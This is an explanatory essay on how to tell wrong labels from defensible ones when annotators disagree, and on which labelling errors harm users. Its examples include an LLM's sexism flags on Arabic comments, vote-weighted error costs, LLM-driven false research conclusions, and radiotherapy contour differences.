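Bazaid and Zubiaga say they cannot tell from their data whether the 23 unanimous verdicts reflect a bias against religious content in GPT-5.6 Terra. The model may associate religious vocabulary with sexism, or it may apply "discriminates against women" to any dress rule that binds only women, and either would produce the same flags.

The codebook doesn't settle the matter, because its eight types of sexism and five kinds of acceptable comment don't include religious advice about dress. The annotators evidently read such advice the same way, but each panel consisted of two men and one woman, all aged 20 to 31. Another panel from the same country might have split.

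An experiment could distinguish bias from a different interpretation of the norm. If the model kept flagging religious comments that place no demands on women, that would point to bias. If the flags disappeared once the prompt included a statement that religious advice is acceptable, the cause was probably a different interpretation.

Bazaid and Zubiaga ran a similar experiment that explained a different pattern. When they gave GPT-5.6 Terra a gender-neutral definition of sexism, it alone flagged 115 comments, 22 of which were criticisms of men. When they gave it the annotators' definition, which concerns only women, it alone flagged 89 comments, and only one was a criticism of men. The pattern of flagging criticisms of men therefore came from the wording of the definition. The other false positives fell only from 93 to 88.

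Missing instructions may explain why the model alone flagged 12 attacks on individual women. Its prompt contained the definition of sexism but not the annotators' guidance, illustrated with an example, that criticising a particular woman for reasons unrelated to her gender is not sexist. One would have to give the model the full guidelines before calling these machine errors.

### Categories that follow the labels

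Only one person did the coding, which is a weakness in any study of this kind because someone else might not have counted 35 religious prescriptions.

The categories also match the majority labels suspiciously closely. In twelve of the thirteen main categories, all the comments have the same majority label. Comments about modesty are coded as "religious or modesty prescription" if the majority found them acceptable and "modesty policing" if it found them sexist. The two groups may really differ in tone, but a coder who knows the label can easily find a category name that justifies it. Categories named this way seem to explain the annotators' verdicts but only repeat them. A second coder could test whether the distinction holds by sorting the comments in shuffled order without seeing the labels.

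Because the coder looked only at errors, we don't know how often the model errs on each kind of comment. If the test set contains 50 religious prescriptions that the majority considered not sexist, 35 flags mean that GPT-5.6 Terra errs on at least 70% of them. If it contains 350, the rate could be as low as 10%, compared with roughly 27% for all comments that the majority considered not sexist, and the model might handle religious advice better than most other content. Coding a random sample of correctly labelled comments as well would let us estimate the error rate for each kind.

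AraBERT and MARBERT both flagged 24 acceptable comments that GPT-5.6 Terra did not. If these had the same mix of topics as the comments that only GPT-5.6 Terra flagged, about nine would be religious prescriptions. Only one is, by subtraction from the published counts. All the models saw the same comments, so an abundance of religious comments cannot explain the difference. But the two smaller models were trained on the annotators' labels, so the difference shows only that the annotators' reading is consistent enough for a model to learn.

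Categories invented after seeing the errors can also reflect chance. Suppose a theme occurs in 10% of all comments and has nothing to do with errors. Among 40 errors, we would expect it four times, and the chance of seeing it eight or more times is only 4%. But a coder who would notice any of thirty such themes, all unrelated to one another, has about a 70% chance of finding at least one that occurs that often. The coder can address this by defining the categories on one half of the errors and counting them in the other half.

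These precautions matter less for small, simple schemes, such as the ImageNet panel's four kinds of mistake or the division into boundary and conceptual errors. Fewer categories mean fewer chances to find an accidental pattern, although the label can still influence a coder.

### Contested comments that the model does not notice

If a model were uncertain about the same comments that divide people, a researcher could use its uncertainty to find contested comments without paying for more votes. Bazaid and Zubiaga asked GPT-5.6 Terra how many of three annotators would call each comment sexist, averaged its answers over three runs, and counted an average near the middle as uncertain. They measured how often a randomly chosen contested comment scored as more uncertain than a randomly chosen unanimous one. Guessing would give 50%.

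The model scored 54% to 62%. A simple program that only weighs which words occur in a comment scored 59% to 60%, and the best of the trained Arabic models scored 67%. The models made more errors on contested comments, but their outputs barely indicated which comments were contested.

This seems to conflict with other results. Nakamura and colleagues found that thirteen models disagreed with each other much more on texts that divided people. But a single model asked to predict votes has only its own reading of a text, while a panel of models has several. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models could answer questions about court opinions with "unknown" or "hard to say", and they did so more often when the three annotators agreed less. For most of the models, these answers were also the most common type of mismatch with the human label, ahead of choosing the opposite answer.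 The format and subject of the question may therefore determine whether a model's uncertainty resembles people's. Anyone who wants to rely on a model's uncertainty should first test it on items with several human labels.

### Missed cells and misnamed cells

When annotators have to find items before naming them, they can disagree about which items are present and about what to call them, and a single score mixes the two. In *Pan-tumor T-lymphocyte detection using deep neural networks*, Wilm, Ihling and colleagues (2023) asked three pathologists to mark every cell in 20 regions of tumour tissue and label it as a tumour cell, a T-lymphocyte (a kind of immune cell) or some other cell.

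Wilm and colleagues calculated different versions of Cohen's kappa to separate missed cells from misnamed ones. One version treats "missed" as a label of its own, and another uses only the cells that both people marked. Suppose two pathologists look at 100 cells, half tumour cells and half lymphocytes, and each marks 86. They mark 72 of the same cells and give the same name to 70 of those. Kappa is 0.51 when missed cells count and 0.94 when they don't. The two disagree mostly because they overlook different cells, but the low value would make it look as if they can't tell the cell types apart.

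The real data had the same pattern. When two pathologists had marked the same cell, they agreed almost perfectly on its name, and most of their disagreement came from cells that one of them had missed. One pathologist marked 28,229 cells and the others 23,188 and 22,170. The high agreement on names may overstate how consistently they identify cells, though, because people are more likely to skip the cells that are hard to identify.

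Whether a missed cell counts as a machine error also depends on which cells the reference includes. Wilm and colleagues assumed that pathologists rarely mark a cell that isn't there, so their reference includes every cell that at least one pathologist marked. An automated labeller that overlooks a cell is therefore counted as wrong even if two of the three pathologists overlooked it too. The assumption is reasonable for counting cells, but a fair comparison with people should report such cells separately. The scoring of cell names is lenient, because the reference leaves out the 8% of cells on which the pathologists' labels were tied.

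Wilm and colleagues' automated labeller agreed with the pathologists about as well as they agreed with each other, except on lung tumours, where it agreed with them less. In the example images, most of the mislabelled cells were at tumour margins, where the pathologists also disagreed about which cells belonged to the tumour. Ambiguity or difficulty could explain these errors. In one lung sample, the labeller mistook many surrounding cells with unusually broad bodies for tumour cells. Machine error is a more likely explanation there, given the labeller's lower agreement on lung tumours. Wilm and colleagues did not count the errors in each location, so this pattern is based on the examples they inspected.

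### Where a phrase begins and ends

The same problem arises when annotators mark passages of text. Researchers who combine the results of clinical trials need to extract the participants, treatments and outcomes from each report. *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation* (Schmidt, Finnerty Mutlu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 117 publications on automating this work. Annotators often disagreed about how long the marked passage should be, and two different passages in one sentence could both be correct.

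Suppose an annotator marks "adults with type 2 diabetes" and the labeller marks "120 adults with type 2 diabetes". Strict scoring requires identical passages, so the labeller gets an F1 score of 0. Word-by-word scoring gives it 0.91. For one dataset in the review, agreement between annotators was 85.6% under a strict rule and 93.9% under a relaxed one, so more than half of the apparent disagreement was about where passages start or end.

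Schmidt and colleagues point out that a model trained on one group's annotations will produce "artificial errors" when a researcher tests it against annotations from a group that marks longer or shorter passages. These errors should mostly run in one direction. For instance, the model might always include the number of participants. A sentence in the codebook could remove such errors. In another project in the review, annotators revised the guidelines and scope of an existing dataset, and kappa rose from 0.3 to 0.74.

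Relaxed scoring can be too lenient, however. If the annotator marks "adults without type 2 diabetes" and the labeller marks only "type 2 diabetes", the labeller gets a word-level score of 0.75 even though it has reversed the meaning. Boundary differences therefore need to be sorted into at least two groups, based on whether the extra or missing words change what the passage means.

Some machine labels capture the right meaning but still break the codebook. *Large Language Models as Automatic Annotators and Annotation Adjudicators* (2026) deals with extracting opinions from reviews. For a review that began "It arrived so fast", language models gave "delivery" as the thing being praised. The reviewer meant that, but the codebook allowed only words that occur in the text, so the label is a machine error by the written rule. The same is not true of another case, in which a model filed an opinion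 under the laptop in general and the reference label filed it under the laptop's performance. Exact matching counted both as complete failures.

### Reasons in the label, the image and the task

Differences can also be sorted by their cause. In *Is a picture of a bird a bird?*, Parrish, Hao and colleagues (2024) used 10,668 pairs of an image and a label from a contest to find photographs that image classifiers had probably mislabelled. For each pair, 19 raters said whether the label applied. Two researchers then examined about 2,000 pairs and listed seven reasons for machine errors, such as a misleading background, an artistic depiction or an ambiguous label. For each of 8,326 disputed pairs, 14 new raters judged whether the machine had been right and, if not, chose a reason.

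People broadly agreed on 710 pairs that all six classifiers got wrong. Raters blamed visual similarity for 55% of these errors, as when a bat looks like a bird, and an ambiguous label for only 4%. The 710 pairs exclude those on which people disagreed, so the 4% figure doesn't show that ambiguity is rare. A reason also needed support from only a quarter of the raters (four of 14), so most raters could have rejected it.

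For over a third of the pairs, no answer had the support of two-thirds of the raters. Parrish and colleagues trace such disagreement to several sources. Sometimes the label was unclear, since "bird" might or might not include a roast chicken or a team mascot. Sometimes the image lacked information, as with people in white coats who could be physicians or laboratory staff. The raters' backgrounds also contributed. For one drawing of a bird, 92% of American raters accepted the label, while 86% of Indian raters were unsure.

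In the statistical analysis, the set-up of the task mattered more than the label or the raters' country, but all three together explained only 16% of the variation left after allowing for individual raters' habits. When the question changed from whether the label applied to whether the machine was correct, the verdict changed on 35.8% of the pairs. Almost all of these changes were to or from "no clear answer", and only 15 pairs switched between a clear yes and a clear no.

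*Is a picture of a bird a bird* (Parrish, Laszlo and Aroyo, 2023), an earlier version of the study, includes an illustration of a red-breasted flycatcher. When asked directly, 63% of raters were unsure whether it counted as a bird. When other raters were told that a machine had answered no, 93% of them said the machine was wrong. The list of reasons for machine errors may have helped them decide by, in effect, adding a rule to the codebook. It named "artistic depiction of the label" as something that misleads machines, which implies that a drawn bird is a bird.

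The change of raters, as well as the wording, could have caused the changes, because different people answered the two questions and Canadian raters took part only in the earlier round. Some verdicts would have changed with new raters even under the original wording. Asking a new group the original question would show how many.

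## Which differences harm the people who use the labels

Vote splits, expert reviews and difference patterns help to decide whether a label is wrong, but whether the label does harm depends on how people use it. For example, whether a drawing of a flycatcher counts as a bird matters to someone assembling a field guide, but not to someone counting the visitors to a garden feeder.

Suppose the codebook for labelling dogs doesn't mention wolves. A car brakes whenever an automated labeller reports a dog in the road, and a family uses the same labeller to sort its holiday photographs.

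| | The label changes what happens | The label changes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | "No dog" for a terrier in the road, so the car doesn't brake | "No dog" for a terrier in an album that nobody searches |
| Defensible label | "No dog" for a wolf in the road, so the car doesn't brake | "No dog" for a wolf in the same album |

A codebook that has no rule for labelling wolves is good enough for the album but not for the car, because the car would hit the wolf even though reviewers would accept the labeller's answer.

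In radiotherapy, software can outline the tumour and nearby organs on a scan to show planners where to aim the radiation and what to avoid. *External evaluation of a deep learning-based algorithm* compares automatic outlines of lung tumours and the oesophagus with reference outlines. The better of two automatic methods made the oesophagus 23% too small, yet the average dose calculated for it hardly changed. Its tumour outlines had nearly the right volume (11.4 cubic centimetres instead of 11.6), but the dose reaching at least 98% of the outlined tumour differed significantly, at 50.7 gray (the unit of radiation dose) instead of 53.6. Two outlines of equal volume can lie in different places, so the tumour outlines were not necessarily defensible. But anyone who compared only the volumes would have worried about the oesophagus rather than the tumour.

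### Weighting mistakes by the vote split

An error rate counts every mistake alike. Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, propose a score that gives each item its own cost. They call it normalized excess cost, or NEC:

NEC = total cost of the items labelled wrongly / total cost of all items

If every item costs the same, NEC equals the error rate. Random guessing scores 50% on average under any set of costs.

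In principle, an item's cost is how much better the right answer is than the wrong one. In fraud detection this could be a sum of money, but nobody keeps accounts for a misjudged comment. Kang and Mussmann therefore derive the cost from the annotators' votes:

cost = | ln( (yes votes + 1) / (no votes + 1) ) |

Adding 1 to each count keeps the penalty finite when the vote is unanimous. The penalty for a mistake is ln 11, or 2.40, on an item with a 10 to 0 vote. It is ln(7/5), or 0.34, on a 6 to 4 item, about a seventh as much, and zero on a 5 to 5 item.

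The labeller that disagreed with the majority of five annotators on 20 of 100 items does better on this score than on the usual one.

| Vote split | Items | Mistakes | Cost of one mistake | Cost of the mistakes | Cost of all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 30 | 12 | 0.29 | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| 4 to 1 | 20 | 5 | 0.92 | 4.6 | 18.3 |
| 5 to 0 | 50 | 3 | 1.79 | 5.4 | 89.6 |
| All | 100 | 20 | | 13.4 | 116.5 |

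Its error rate is 20% and its NEC is 11.5%. The three mistakes on unanimous items make up 40% of the cost.

Kang and Mussmann tested the score on four datasets. The largest contains 1.8 million online comments that crowd workers judged for toxicity. A simple program that weighs the words in a comment mislabelled 5.3% of the comments, but its NEC was only 1.8%, because most of its mistakes were on comments the annotators disagreed on. A language model trained for the task mislabelled 4.7% and had the same NEC. For photographs of turkeys with possible injuries, an image classifier had an error rate of 6.7% and an NEC of 4.2%.

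The 1.8% is less impressive than it looks. One training method failed and produced a program that gave nearly every comment the same label. Its NEC was 97%, but each comment has only two possible labels, so reversing all its answers would give an NEC of 3%. A filter that lets every comment through should score about the same, though it catches no toxic comments. Its NEC would be low because most comments are harmless and annotators agree about them, while toxic comments are rarer and tend to have closer votes.

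The exact figure also depends on how votes are turned into costs. Switching to an entropy-based formula halves the NEC on the toxicity data to 0.9%. But NEC and the error rate rank labellers in almost the same order (rank correlations of about 0.95 to 0.98), so NEC is more useful for finding where a labeller errs than for choosing between labellers.

### Doubt is not the same as stakes

A split vote shows that people are unsure, but not how much harm a wrong label could do. The experts in the brain-recording study were divided over status epilepticus, a seizure emergency. Alsherbini and colleagues point out that a false diagnosis can lead to harmful escalation of treatment, and a missed one to avoidable brain injury. If three of five experts see the emergency and the software misses it, the vote-based penalty is 0.29. The penalty for a false alarm on a recording that all five call negative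 is 1.79, about six times as large, although a doctor might dismiss the alarm within a minute.

Kang and Mussmann's own definition of cost shows what the votes leave out. Let p be the probability of an emergency, M the harm of missing one, and F the harm of a false alarm. The advantage of raising the alarm over staying silent is then

advantage = p × M − (1 − p) × F

A positive result means the software should raise the alarm, and its size is the harm caused by the wrong choice. The table sets F to 1 and uses the share of experts who see an emergency as a rough estimate of p.

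| Experts who see an emergency | Advantage if a miss is as bad as a false alarm (M = 1) | Advantage if a miss is ten times as bad (M = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.2 | 5.6 |
| 2 of 5 | −0.2 | 3.4 |
| 0 of 5 | −1 | −1 |

When the two mistakes are equally bad, contested recordings matter least, as assumed in the vote-based cost. When a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, both contested recordings matter more than the one that all five experts call negative. The software should then raise the alarm for the recording on which only two experts see an emergency, even though the majority label is "no".

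Kang and Mussmann say the costs need not be exact, as long as the items with higher costs matter more. That is reasonable for many comments, where removing a borderline joke does less damage than letting through an obvious threat. But it doesn't work for the seizure example, where a recording that annotators disagree about can matter more than one they all label negative.

Their second reply is stronger. NEC can use costs from any source, so a hospital can replace the vote-based costs with its own estimates of harm to patients. For one dataset, they use no votes and base the cost on how far a patient's blood pressure is from the threshold for hypertension. Using outside costs removes the objection, but the method is then no longer convenient, because somebody has to estimate the harm.

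Kang and Mussmann also warn that calling contested items "low-cost" can excuse poor results for groups that few annotators belong to. If only one annotator in ten knows that a phrase is a slur, the vote will be 9 to 1 against calling it toxic, and a filter that correctly flags it will be penalized heavily. If four knew, the vote would be 6 to 4 and the penalty would be about a fifth as large. They recommend reporting who the annotators were and checking whether low agreement is concentrated on items about particular groups.

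### Research conclusions that change with the labeller

Social scientists usually want to know how common something is, or whether it is more common in one group than another, and seldom care about the label of a single text. For these questions, which texts are mislabeled can matter more than how many.

Suppose a researcher compares 500 comments from religious channels with 500 from secular channels, and each set contains 100 sexist comments. An automated labeller flags all 200 sexist comments, but also 50 acceptable ones. If the false flags are split equally between the sets, the labeller marks 25% of each as sexist, and the researcher correctly concludes that the sets don't differ. If the false flags all fall on religious advice, as many of GPT-5.6 Terra's did in the study of Arabic comments, the rates are 30% for the religious set and 20% for the secular one. The labeller's accuracy is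 95% in both cases, but in the second the researcher would report a statistically significant difference that does not exist.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this kind of thing happens. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science studies and formulated 2,361 hypotheses, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis with the human labels, then again with labels from 18 language models under several prompts, and counted three kinds of wrong conclusion:

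- finding a difference where the human labels show none
- missing a difference that the human labels show
- finding a significant difference in the opposite direction

The overall risk is the sum of the three rates divided by two, because the first rate applies only to hypotheses without a real difference and the other two only to hypotheses with one. This risk was about 31% for the best models and about 50% for the smallest. A researcher who ignored the labels and always reported "no difference" would also have a risk of 50%. Even when a model's labels gave a significant difference in the right direction, the estimated size of that difference was off by an average of 41% to 77%, depending on the model.

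The risk ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for classifying ideology or the framing of an issue. It was highest, at nearly 70%, when the result from human labels was close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some of these reversals are smaller than they sound, because changing a handful of labels can move a result across the threshold. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that the human result is also only an estimate. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, and the stronger ones had a lower risk, so current models may do better.

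The study found no correlation between the risk and how well the human annotators had agreed. But it could hardly have detected an effect of ambiguity, because when several people had labelled an item, the researchers removed it if those people disagreed. The study does show that mistakes on apparently clear texts are enough to change a conclusion.

A small number of human labels protected surprisingly well against false discoveries. With only 100 human labels and no machine labels, about 10% of the hypotheses without a real difference appeared to have one. Combining human and machine labels without a statistical correction raised this to 30–40%. But a small sample misses many real differences, and the corrections that reduced false discoveries increased the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points. Which method is less harmful therefore depends on whether a false discovery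 or a missed difference would do more damage.

### Reporting a range instead of one number

The human labels in that comparison serve as the truth, which makes no sense for texts with two defensible labels. For these, Nakamura and colleagues propose what they call ambiguity-aware bounds. The researcher counts every ambiguous text first as "no" and then as "yes", and reports both results:

lowest share = clear positives / all texts

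highest share = (clear positives + ambiguous texts) / all texts

If 240 of 1,000 texts are clearly positive and 200 are ambiguous, the share of positive texts lies between 24% and 44%. The width of this range equals the share of ambiguous texts. The ambiguity does no harm if a researcher only wants to know whether the concept appears in fewer than half of the texts, but it does if they want to know whether it appears in more than a third.

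The simple version assumes that the labels on the clear texts are correct, and it still requires someone to find the ambiguous texts. Nakamura and colleagues use disagreement among language models as a first guess, then correct it with a random sample that people review. For example, the models might disagree on 150 of the 1,000 texts. If reviewers read a random 100 and find 20 ambiguous texts, but the models disagreed on only 15 of that 100, the guess is too low by 5 in 100, and the corrected estimate is 200. They advise reviewers to call a text ambiguous when in doubt, because missing ambiguous texts can make the range too narrow and give false confidence, while including too many makes it wider than necessary.

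Comparisons between groups are easier to distort. For example, the 1,000 texts could form two groups of 500, each with 100 ambiguous texts, where the first group has 130 clear positives and the second has 110.

| How the ambiguous texts count | First group | Second group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All as "no" | 26% | 22% | +4 points |
| All as "yes" | 46% | 42% | +4 points |
| "Yes" only in the first group | 46% | 22% | +24 points |
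| "Yes" only in the second group | 26% | 42% | −16 points |

The bounds run from −16 to +24 points, so they don't show which group has the higher share. But if the researcher applies the same reading to both groups, the difference is 4 points under either reading. The extremes require a different reading for each group, which would be hard to defend unless the groups express themselves differently. The range includes every combination of defensible labels, even some that no sensible codebook would produce.

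Nakamura and colleagues applied the method to United Nations speeches on climate change. The original study examined whether the permanent members of the Security Council present climate change as a security threat more often than other states do, and whether small island states do so less often. The three researchers reviewed 200 passages and found 24 ambiguous. One described climate change as a grave threat to humankind's survival but did not mention the Security Council's role, which was part of the original definition. Two standard analyses that gave every passage a single label produced much narrower ranges than the method did, but other defensible labels could reverse the sign of an estimated difference. A diplomat or campaigner who relied on the narrow range could draw a conclusion that depends on how someone happened to read a few dozen speeches.

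### From outlines to radiation doses

A patient receives only one treatment, even where researchers could report a range. In *A fully automated machine-learning-based workflow for radiation treatment planning in prostate cancer*, Bolten, Neugebauer and colleagues (2025) examined how differences between automatic and human outlines affected the dose. Six experienced radiation oncologists and an automatic tool each outlined the prostate on scans of five patients. This outline is the clinical target. Adding a safety margin gives the planning target, almost all of which should receive at least 95% of the prescribed dose.

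The researchers made a treatment plan for each of the 35 outlines and checked what dose each plan would deliver to the other outlines. This shows how differences between outlines would affect treatment, and the six human outlines show how much variation is normal.

The automatic clinical targets had a median volume of 47.1 cubic centimetres, compared with 62.7 for the oncologists' targets. The table shows the results of evaluating plans against outlines they were not designed for. Coverage is the share of the target that receives at least 95% of the prescribed dose.

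| | Plans based on oncologists' outlines | Plans based on automatic outlines |
|---|---|---|
| Change in coverage of another oncologist's planning target | −5.9% | −15.0% |
| Change in coverage of another oncologist's clinical target | −0.3% | −1.7% |
| Share of the bladder receiving at least 50 gray | 14.8% | 9.4% |
| Share of the rectum receiving at least 50 gray | 19.3% | 17.8% |

Most of the lost coverage was in the safety margin. The prostate as the oncologists had drawn it lost little, and the bladder and rectum, where radiation causes side effects, received less of it.

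Bolten and colleagues conclude that the automatic plans fall within the normal variation between oncologists, because their average loss of 15.0% is inside the range that should contain 95% of human plans. That range extends to a loss of 18.3%. This test is lenient because it compares an average with the extremes of individual plans. If the human results follow a bell curve, the average automatic plan covered the margin less well than about nine in ten human plans.

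It isn't clear whether any patient would be worse off, because the study covered only five low-risk patients, without follow-up. The experts judged none of the outlines anatomically wrong, and the differences were mainly at the two ends of the prostate, where its boundary is hard to see on the scan. The tool's developers may also have trained it on outlines from hospitals that define the target differently. The differences are defensible, but they change the treatment, perhaps for the better if the smaller outline is right.

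A second prostate study shows that whether differences between outlines appear harmful can depend on how the treatment plans are compared. In *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* (Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues, 2025), two oncologists drew outlines by hand and later corrected automatic ones. When the researchers applied a fixed plan, based on a consensus outline, to either kind of outline, the dose to the planning target was lower. When they made a new plan for each outline, they found no clinically significant differences. The comparison with a fixed plan is the better warning of harm, because a new plan can meet all its goals for an outline that misses part of the prostate.

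The Dice coefficient, the most common score for outlines, would not have revealed much of this. It measures how far two outlines overlap, with 1 for identical outlines. In Bolten and colleagues' study it averaged 0.90 between oncologists and 0.86 between the tool and an oncologist, a small gap for outlines that differ by a quarter in volume. *From Vision to Context* (2026), a review of software that outlines tumour targets in response to prompts, points out that the score also doesn't show whether an outline is too small or too large. All thirteen studies in the review reported the Dice coefficient, but none examined the effect on the dose.

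The location of a difference can matter more than its size. *Salivary glands auto-segmentation in head and neck radiotherapy* explains that a small error can substantially change the estimated dose to an organ where the dose falls steeply, while a larger error may have little effect where the dose is low and even.

Small differences can also change a decision by moving a value across a limit. In *Cross‐anatomical evaluation of a deep‐learning auto‐contouring system*, doses and volumes based on automatic and manual outlines were within 5% of each other for 88.1% of structures. Yet 24.6% of all dose-limit violations appeared only with the automatic outlines, and 1.7% only with the manual ones. A planner who relied on the automatic outlines would miss few violations but might weaken some treatments to fix problems that the manual outlines don't show.

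### Mistakes that users do not notice

A mistake does less harm if somebody notices it, since a planner who spots a bad outline can redraw it. In *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2022) tested which mistakes people notice. They used sentences in which people described a laptop or a jacket they wanted to buy, so the true label was known even when the sentence didn't reveal it. Before the test, other people tried to sort the sentences by product. Everybody got the easy ones right, 70% to 80% got the difficult ones right, and people split about evenly on the impossible ones, such as "I am going to buy a new cheap one".

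In the main experiment, 225 participants each saw 30 sentences with labels from one of five invented classifiers. They accepted or rejected each label, then estimated how many of the 30 labels were right.

| Sentences | Classifier's mistakes | True accuracy | Accuracy as participants perceived it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 easy, 10 difficult, 10 impossible | 8, all on easy sentences | 73% | 66% |
| The same | 8, all on difficult sentences | 73% | 73% |
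| The same | 8, all on impossible sentences | 73% | 78% |
| The same | None | 100% | 82% |
| 30 easy | None | 100% | 95% |

Three equally accurate classifiers therefore seemed to differ in accuracy by up to 12 percentage points. Ambiguous sentences also made a classifier with no errors look less accurate than it was, which could lead users to abandon it.

Participants said they tended to accept the label when in doubt. On the ten impossible sentences where only two labels were right, they accepted 67% of the labels, so they must have accepted at least 59% of the wrong ones. On the easy sentences with the same number of mistakes, they accepted only 21% of the labels. Participants may have caught more mistakes than users of real software would, because they didn't know that the labels were meant to come from a machine and they had to judge every sentence, which such users rarely do.

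A mistake can do harm even if no one notices it. To a reader, "jacket" is a defensible label for the sentence about "a cheap one", but its writer wanted a laptop. A shop that relied on the label would show this customer the wrong products, yet the vote-based penalty for the mistake would be close to zero.

Experts can also be too accepting of automatic labels. In Arjmandi and colleagues' study, the two oncologists agreed much more when they corrected automatic outlines than when they drew their own, and the Dice coefficient for the prostate rose from 0.78 to 0.89. But for the prostate and rectum, the corrected outlines were generally no closer to the consensus than the hand-drawn ones. Arjmandi and colleagues suggest that automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, may have influenced the corrections. If so, the oncologists agreed more partly because both left alone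 parts of the automatic outlines that they would have drawn differently.

### Rating the harm of each pattern

A researcher who has sorted the mismatches into patterns can rate each pattern on five points. The researcher has to repeat the ratings for each use of the labels.

| Point | What to find out |
|---|---|
| Frequency | How many items in 1,000 show the pattern, estimated from a random sample of all items and not only from the mismatches |
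| Affected users | Who bears the consequences, whether they all belong to one group, and whether anyone from that group was among the annotators |
| Changed decision | In what share of cases the user would have acted differently with the other label |
| Severity | What the changed decision does to the people affected, and whether anyone can undo it |
| Chance of being caught | What share of cases somebody notices in time, tested by inserting known mistakes into the normal work |

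The first, third and fifth points combine into an estimate of how many bad decisions get through:

uncorrected decisions = cases × share that change a decision × share that nobody catches

Suppose a hospital's software raises 60 false alarms in 1,000 recordings. Half of them would lead to unnecessary treatment, but a specialist catches 95% of these, which leaves 1.5 unnecessary treatments. The software also misses two emergencies in the same recordings. Both would have changed the treatment, but nobody checks recordings without an alarm until the next day, which is too late. The missed emergencies are rarer than the false alarms but lead to more uncorrected decisions, 2 compared with 1.5, and the consequences are probably worse.

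Keeping severity out of the multiplication is safer because a single total could rank thousands of badly sorted holiday photographs above one brain injury. The number assigned to the injury would also be a guess. A pattern that can cause serious and permanent harm deserves attention however rare it is.

Some of the earlier patterns look different when rated this way. The religious comments that only GPT-5.6 Terra flagged were about 26 in 1,000. If a platform removes flagged comments automatically, the harm falls on one group of users, and the chance that a mistake is corrected depends on whether they can appeal. If a moderator reads every flagged comment first, most of the harm is the moderator's lost time. The ImageNet panel's division into major and minor mistakes most closely matches the chance of being caught, because obvious mistakes are easier to notice. Confusing two breeds of large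 white dog is a minor mistake that hardly anyone would notice, and it would matter mainly to someone using the label to choose a puppy or a medicine.

The smaller prostate outlines are the hardest of these patterns to rate. They affected the typical patient in the study and changed the radiation dose, which can't be undone after treatment. But the severity of the harm is unknown, and the smaller outlines could even benefit patients, since the bladder and rectum received less radiation. The severity is best left unrated until someone has followed patients treated with both kinds of outline.

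The remedy still depends on whether the labels are wrong. A better model may remove machine errors, but when the labels are defensible, someone has to choose between the readings of the task based on their consequences. For the wolf in the road, the car company could tell the annotators and the automated labeller to answer yes for any animal the car must not hit.
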